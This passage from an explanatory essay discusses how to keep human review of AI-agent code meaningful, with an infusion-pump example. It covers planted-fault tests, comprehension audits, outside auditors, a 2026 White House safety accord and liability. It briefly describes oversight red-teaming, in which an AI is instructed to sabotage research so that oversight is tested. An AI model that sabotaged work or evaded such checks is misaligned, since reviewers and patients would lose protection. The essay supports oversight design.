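A careful reviewer would almost never miss all five planted faults, so the test exposes anyone who approves without reading. It is much worse at identifying weak reviewers, because someone who catches only 30% of faults will usually find at least one of the five. The five reviews take each reviewer four hours a year, and somebody has to write convincing faults. The release server must also be configured not to sign any version with a planted fault, or the test could harm a patient.

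Reviewers may learn to recognise planted changes, or warn each other about them, and the manufacturer has to count false alarms as well.

The same approach can test defences against sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues describe *oversight red-teaming*, a proposal in which an organisation instructs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether the organisation's oversight catches the attempt. The proposal focuses on automated oversight, but a company could test its human reviewers in the same way. A related proposal is to look back at real defects and record how much review each had received. This avoids having to invent faults, but a real defect may hurt someone before anyone discovers it.

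A regulator could also require companies to publish their detection rates, so that a hospital could compare two pump makers. An outside body would need to choose the test faults and keep them secret, because a manufacturer that chose its own would be tempted to pick easy ones. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI publish a related figure, how often people intervene in their agents' work. Neither company reports whether staff understand the work, and neither has said what level of any such figure would make it slow down.

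### Review time, written reasons and the power to stop

Approval software can enforce a minimum review time, so that nobody can approve a 200-line change after 20 seconds, which is too little time to read it. A fixed minimum wastes time on trivial changes, so the minimum should depend on the hazard. A reviewer can easily get around this by opening the change and approving it later without reading it. Daily totals are harder to disguise. Someone who approves 30 changes in an eight-hour day has spent an average of at most 16 minutes on each, and a manager can work this out from existing logs.

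Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people who approve high-stakes outputs justify the decision in their own words. Unlike "Reviewed and looks fine", a justification such as "I typed 100 twenty times in gloves and lost no digits" is useful because it describes a test that a colleague can repeat. But a chatbot can write a convincing justification in seconds, so someone would occasionally have to ask the reviewer about it.

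*Stop-work authority* lets a reviewer halt a release without a manager's permission. An engineer who discovers the lost zero the day before a launch could block the launch, and only the head of software safety could lift the block. This helps engineers resist pressure from a sales team, but not if they are afraid to use it. The manufacturer should therefore check how often reviewers have stopped a release and what happened to their careers afterwards. It is a warning sign if the company has made thousands of changes and nobody has ever stopped one. Some stops will mistakenly delay sound releases, but punishing people for those would discourage justified stops too.

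### Comprehension audits

In a *comprehension audit*, independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of work to find out whether they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues designed the method for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI, and it has no track record yet.

The auditors follow a team's work and select a *contribution*, such as a completed experiment or a redesigned component, which may include many pull requests. They choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or new, or show signs of thin review. Random selection works well if poor understanding is common. If only 5% of contributions would fail an audit, the auditors need 90 random audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, so they have to rely more on warning signs.

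The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral oral exam. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time. For each important aspect of the work, at least one member must be able to answer questions.

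The required depth has three tiers. The last column adapts them to the pump:

| Tier | What it covers | A question about the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and the process that produced it | What happens if a nurse taps zero twice within half a second? |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Which keypad tests failed, and what did the team change? |
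| Limited | The inner workings of AI models | Why did the typing network misjudge one nurse's rhythm? (No full answer required) |

The team can pass, pass conditionally or fail. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for filling gaps in less critical areas. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses the authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal, but the pause normally continues during the appeal. Missing the meeting also leads to a pause, so a team can't avoid the review by being too busy to attend.

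Engineers who had read only the agent's summary would probably fail a question about the double tap. But an engineer could explain the half-second rule perfectly and still believe that nobody types that fast. Under the grading rules for research findings, an error of scientific judgement prompts advice but does not count as a failure of comprehension. A pass is therefore evidence that someone is able to notice a fault, but the work may still contain one.

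### Would the audits work?

Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and unexpected follow-up questions to keep a team from cramming before the meeting. That should work for a large system that takes weeks to learn, but an engineer could learn the pump's four changed lines in an hour.

Auditors may also be lenient with a company that pays them or controls their access. The proposed remedy is a law that would require outside audits and prevent companies from choosing their auditors. For now, companies mostly take part voluntarily, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that this puts the auditors' independence in doubt.

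The pause has a similar weakness, because the company's own engineering and research leaders would enforce it while the auditors monitored compliance. These leaders would face pressure to weaken the audits if a competitor was about to release a better product. Bodkin and colleagues answer that leaders also have reason to keep their own companies from losing understanding, and that publishing the results would help. They consider an outside mandate the strongest protection, which seems right, since a company can waive a rule it imposed on itself.

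Bodkin and colleagues argue that companies should keep human oversight, rather than let AI review AI as some people would prefer, until a strong safety case shows they can do without it. For work that could kill people, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to remove human oversight. But the benefit of human understanding needs evidence too, and nobody has yet shown that teams that pass these audits release fewer dangerous faults.

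The first step would be a trial in which auditors could not stop work. It would run 22 audits over about three months, enough for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that the trial would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding the auditors' initial training. That is about 52 hours per audit, which is too much for every keypad fix but reasonable for a major redesign.

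If nobody failed, the trial would not show whether the company's staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. To help find out, the auditors could also examine a few volunteers who had deliberately not studied the work. If the volunteers passed, the audit would be too easy.

### Outside verifiers and auditors

Outsiders are harder for a manager to pressure, but they may not examine individual outputs at all.

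Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the comprehension-audit proposal, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to license private organisations to verify that AI developers comply with regulation. A government could withdraw the licence of a verifier that approved everything. The verifiers would check the vetting of outputs only if the regulation covered it. If developers could choose their own verifier, they would have a reason to choose a lenient one.

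*Embedded assessors* work inside a company for an extended period. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Assessors with that access could compare approval records with the approved work and notice if staff had stopped reading agents' code. But according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand the work.

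A third arrangement comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the US administration's term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed to it in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that followed in December:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
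| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The safety accord's commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

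The auditors would assess whether each company's controls on its own models work. These controls monitor whether the models behave as intended and what they can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also stresses keeping models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Neither report mentions vetting individual outputs. An auditor might examine such vetting indirectly if a company counted human review of its agents' code among its controls, but the reported terms don't require this.

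These audits would not cover the pump's keypad change. The manufacturer has not signed the accord, and a model with excellent controls could still propose the half-second rule.

### Liability for the person who signs

Personal liability gives reviewers a reason to check even when nobody is watching. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But liability may also lead reviewers to reject sound proposals, since an engineer could face a lawsuit for approving a bad change but rarely for blocking a good one.

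The researcher Madeleine Elish objects that blame tends to fall on people who had little control. Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. As Naito explains it, a human in the loop can absorb responsibility for a system without having meaningful control over it.

Suppose the pump manufacturer's managers send a reviewer 12 changes a day when the reviewer can carefully check only 10. The reviewer approves all 12, and one of them harms a patient. The manufacturer can blame the reviewer, who signed the approval, even though the managers set the workload and chose the AI agent. If only the reviewer is liable, the managers have little reason to change the workload or the agent.

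Dividing liability according to control would be fairer and probably safer. Reviewers would be liable for approving a change without opening it, and the company and its executives would be liable for the workload, the tools and the release date. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a precedent from financial law. It requires chief executives to personally certify their companies' financial reports, so they can't leave all the responsibility to the accountants. Similarly, executives who had to certify that reviewers had enough time would have a reason to check that they did.

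Liability can also conflict with comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues try to avoid scapegoating by making understanding a collective responsibility, protecting participants from retaliation and directing consequences at the organisation. Engineers will admit what they don't understand only if they trust that protection. If a patient's lawyer could use the audit report against an engineer personally, the engineer would have a strong reason to say as little as possible.

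### Rules that depend on AI use

The sign-off rule reported at Amazon would apply only to AI-assisted changes, so enforcing it would require knowing which changes those were. A company can log what its own agents do, but an engineer can also ask a chatbot on a personal phone and type in the answer. Bodkin and colleagues note that a company can track AI use on an engineer's own computer only through voluntary reporting, internal audits, close monitoring of the machine or educated guesses. They found traces of AI in 17% of recent pull requests in the public repositories they studied and treat this as a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace.

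According to Naito, people rely on misleading clues to recognise AI-written text, and their accuracy is modest and varies widely. Detection software would also make mistakes. Suppose half of 1,000 changes are AI-assisted, and a detector recognises 70% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would miss 150 AI-assisted changes and send 50 others for extra review, implicitly accusing the engineers who wrote them.

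Engineers also have reasons not to disclose AI use. Disclosure brings an extra review and a longer wait, and a false answer is unlikely to be discovered. Naito cites experiments in which readers judged the same text less accurate when it was labeled as AI-generated, whether or not the text was true and whether a person or an AI had written it. The rule therefore burdens honest engineers most, and reviewers still have to treat every undeclared change as possibly AI-generated.

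Even if everyone is honest about using AI, "AI-assisted" is hard to define. In the incident Amazon described, an engineer acted on an AI tool's advice. A rule for AI-written code would not have applied, and a rule broad enough to cover advice would apply to almost everything an engineer does after consulting a chatbot.

A rule based on possible harm avoids these problems. The pump manufacturer could require the full review for any change that can affect a dose, whoever or whatever wrote it. Some careful human work would then get more scrutiny than before, but people also make dangerous mistakes in dosing software. The manufacturer should still ask engineers to record their use of AI so that reviewers know what kinds of error to look for. Engineers would have less reason to hide it, because hiding it would not reduce the checking.
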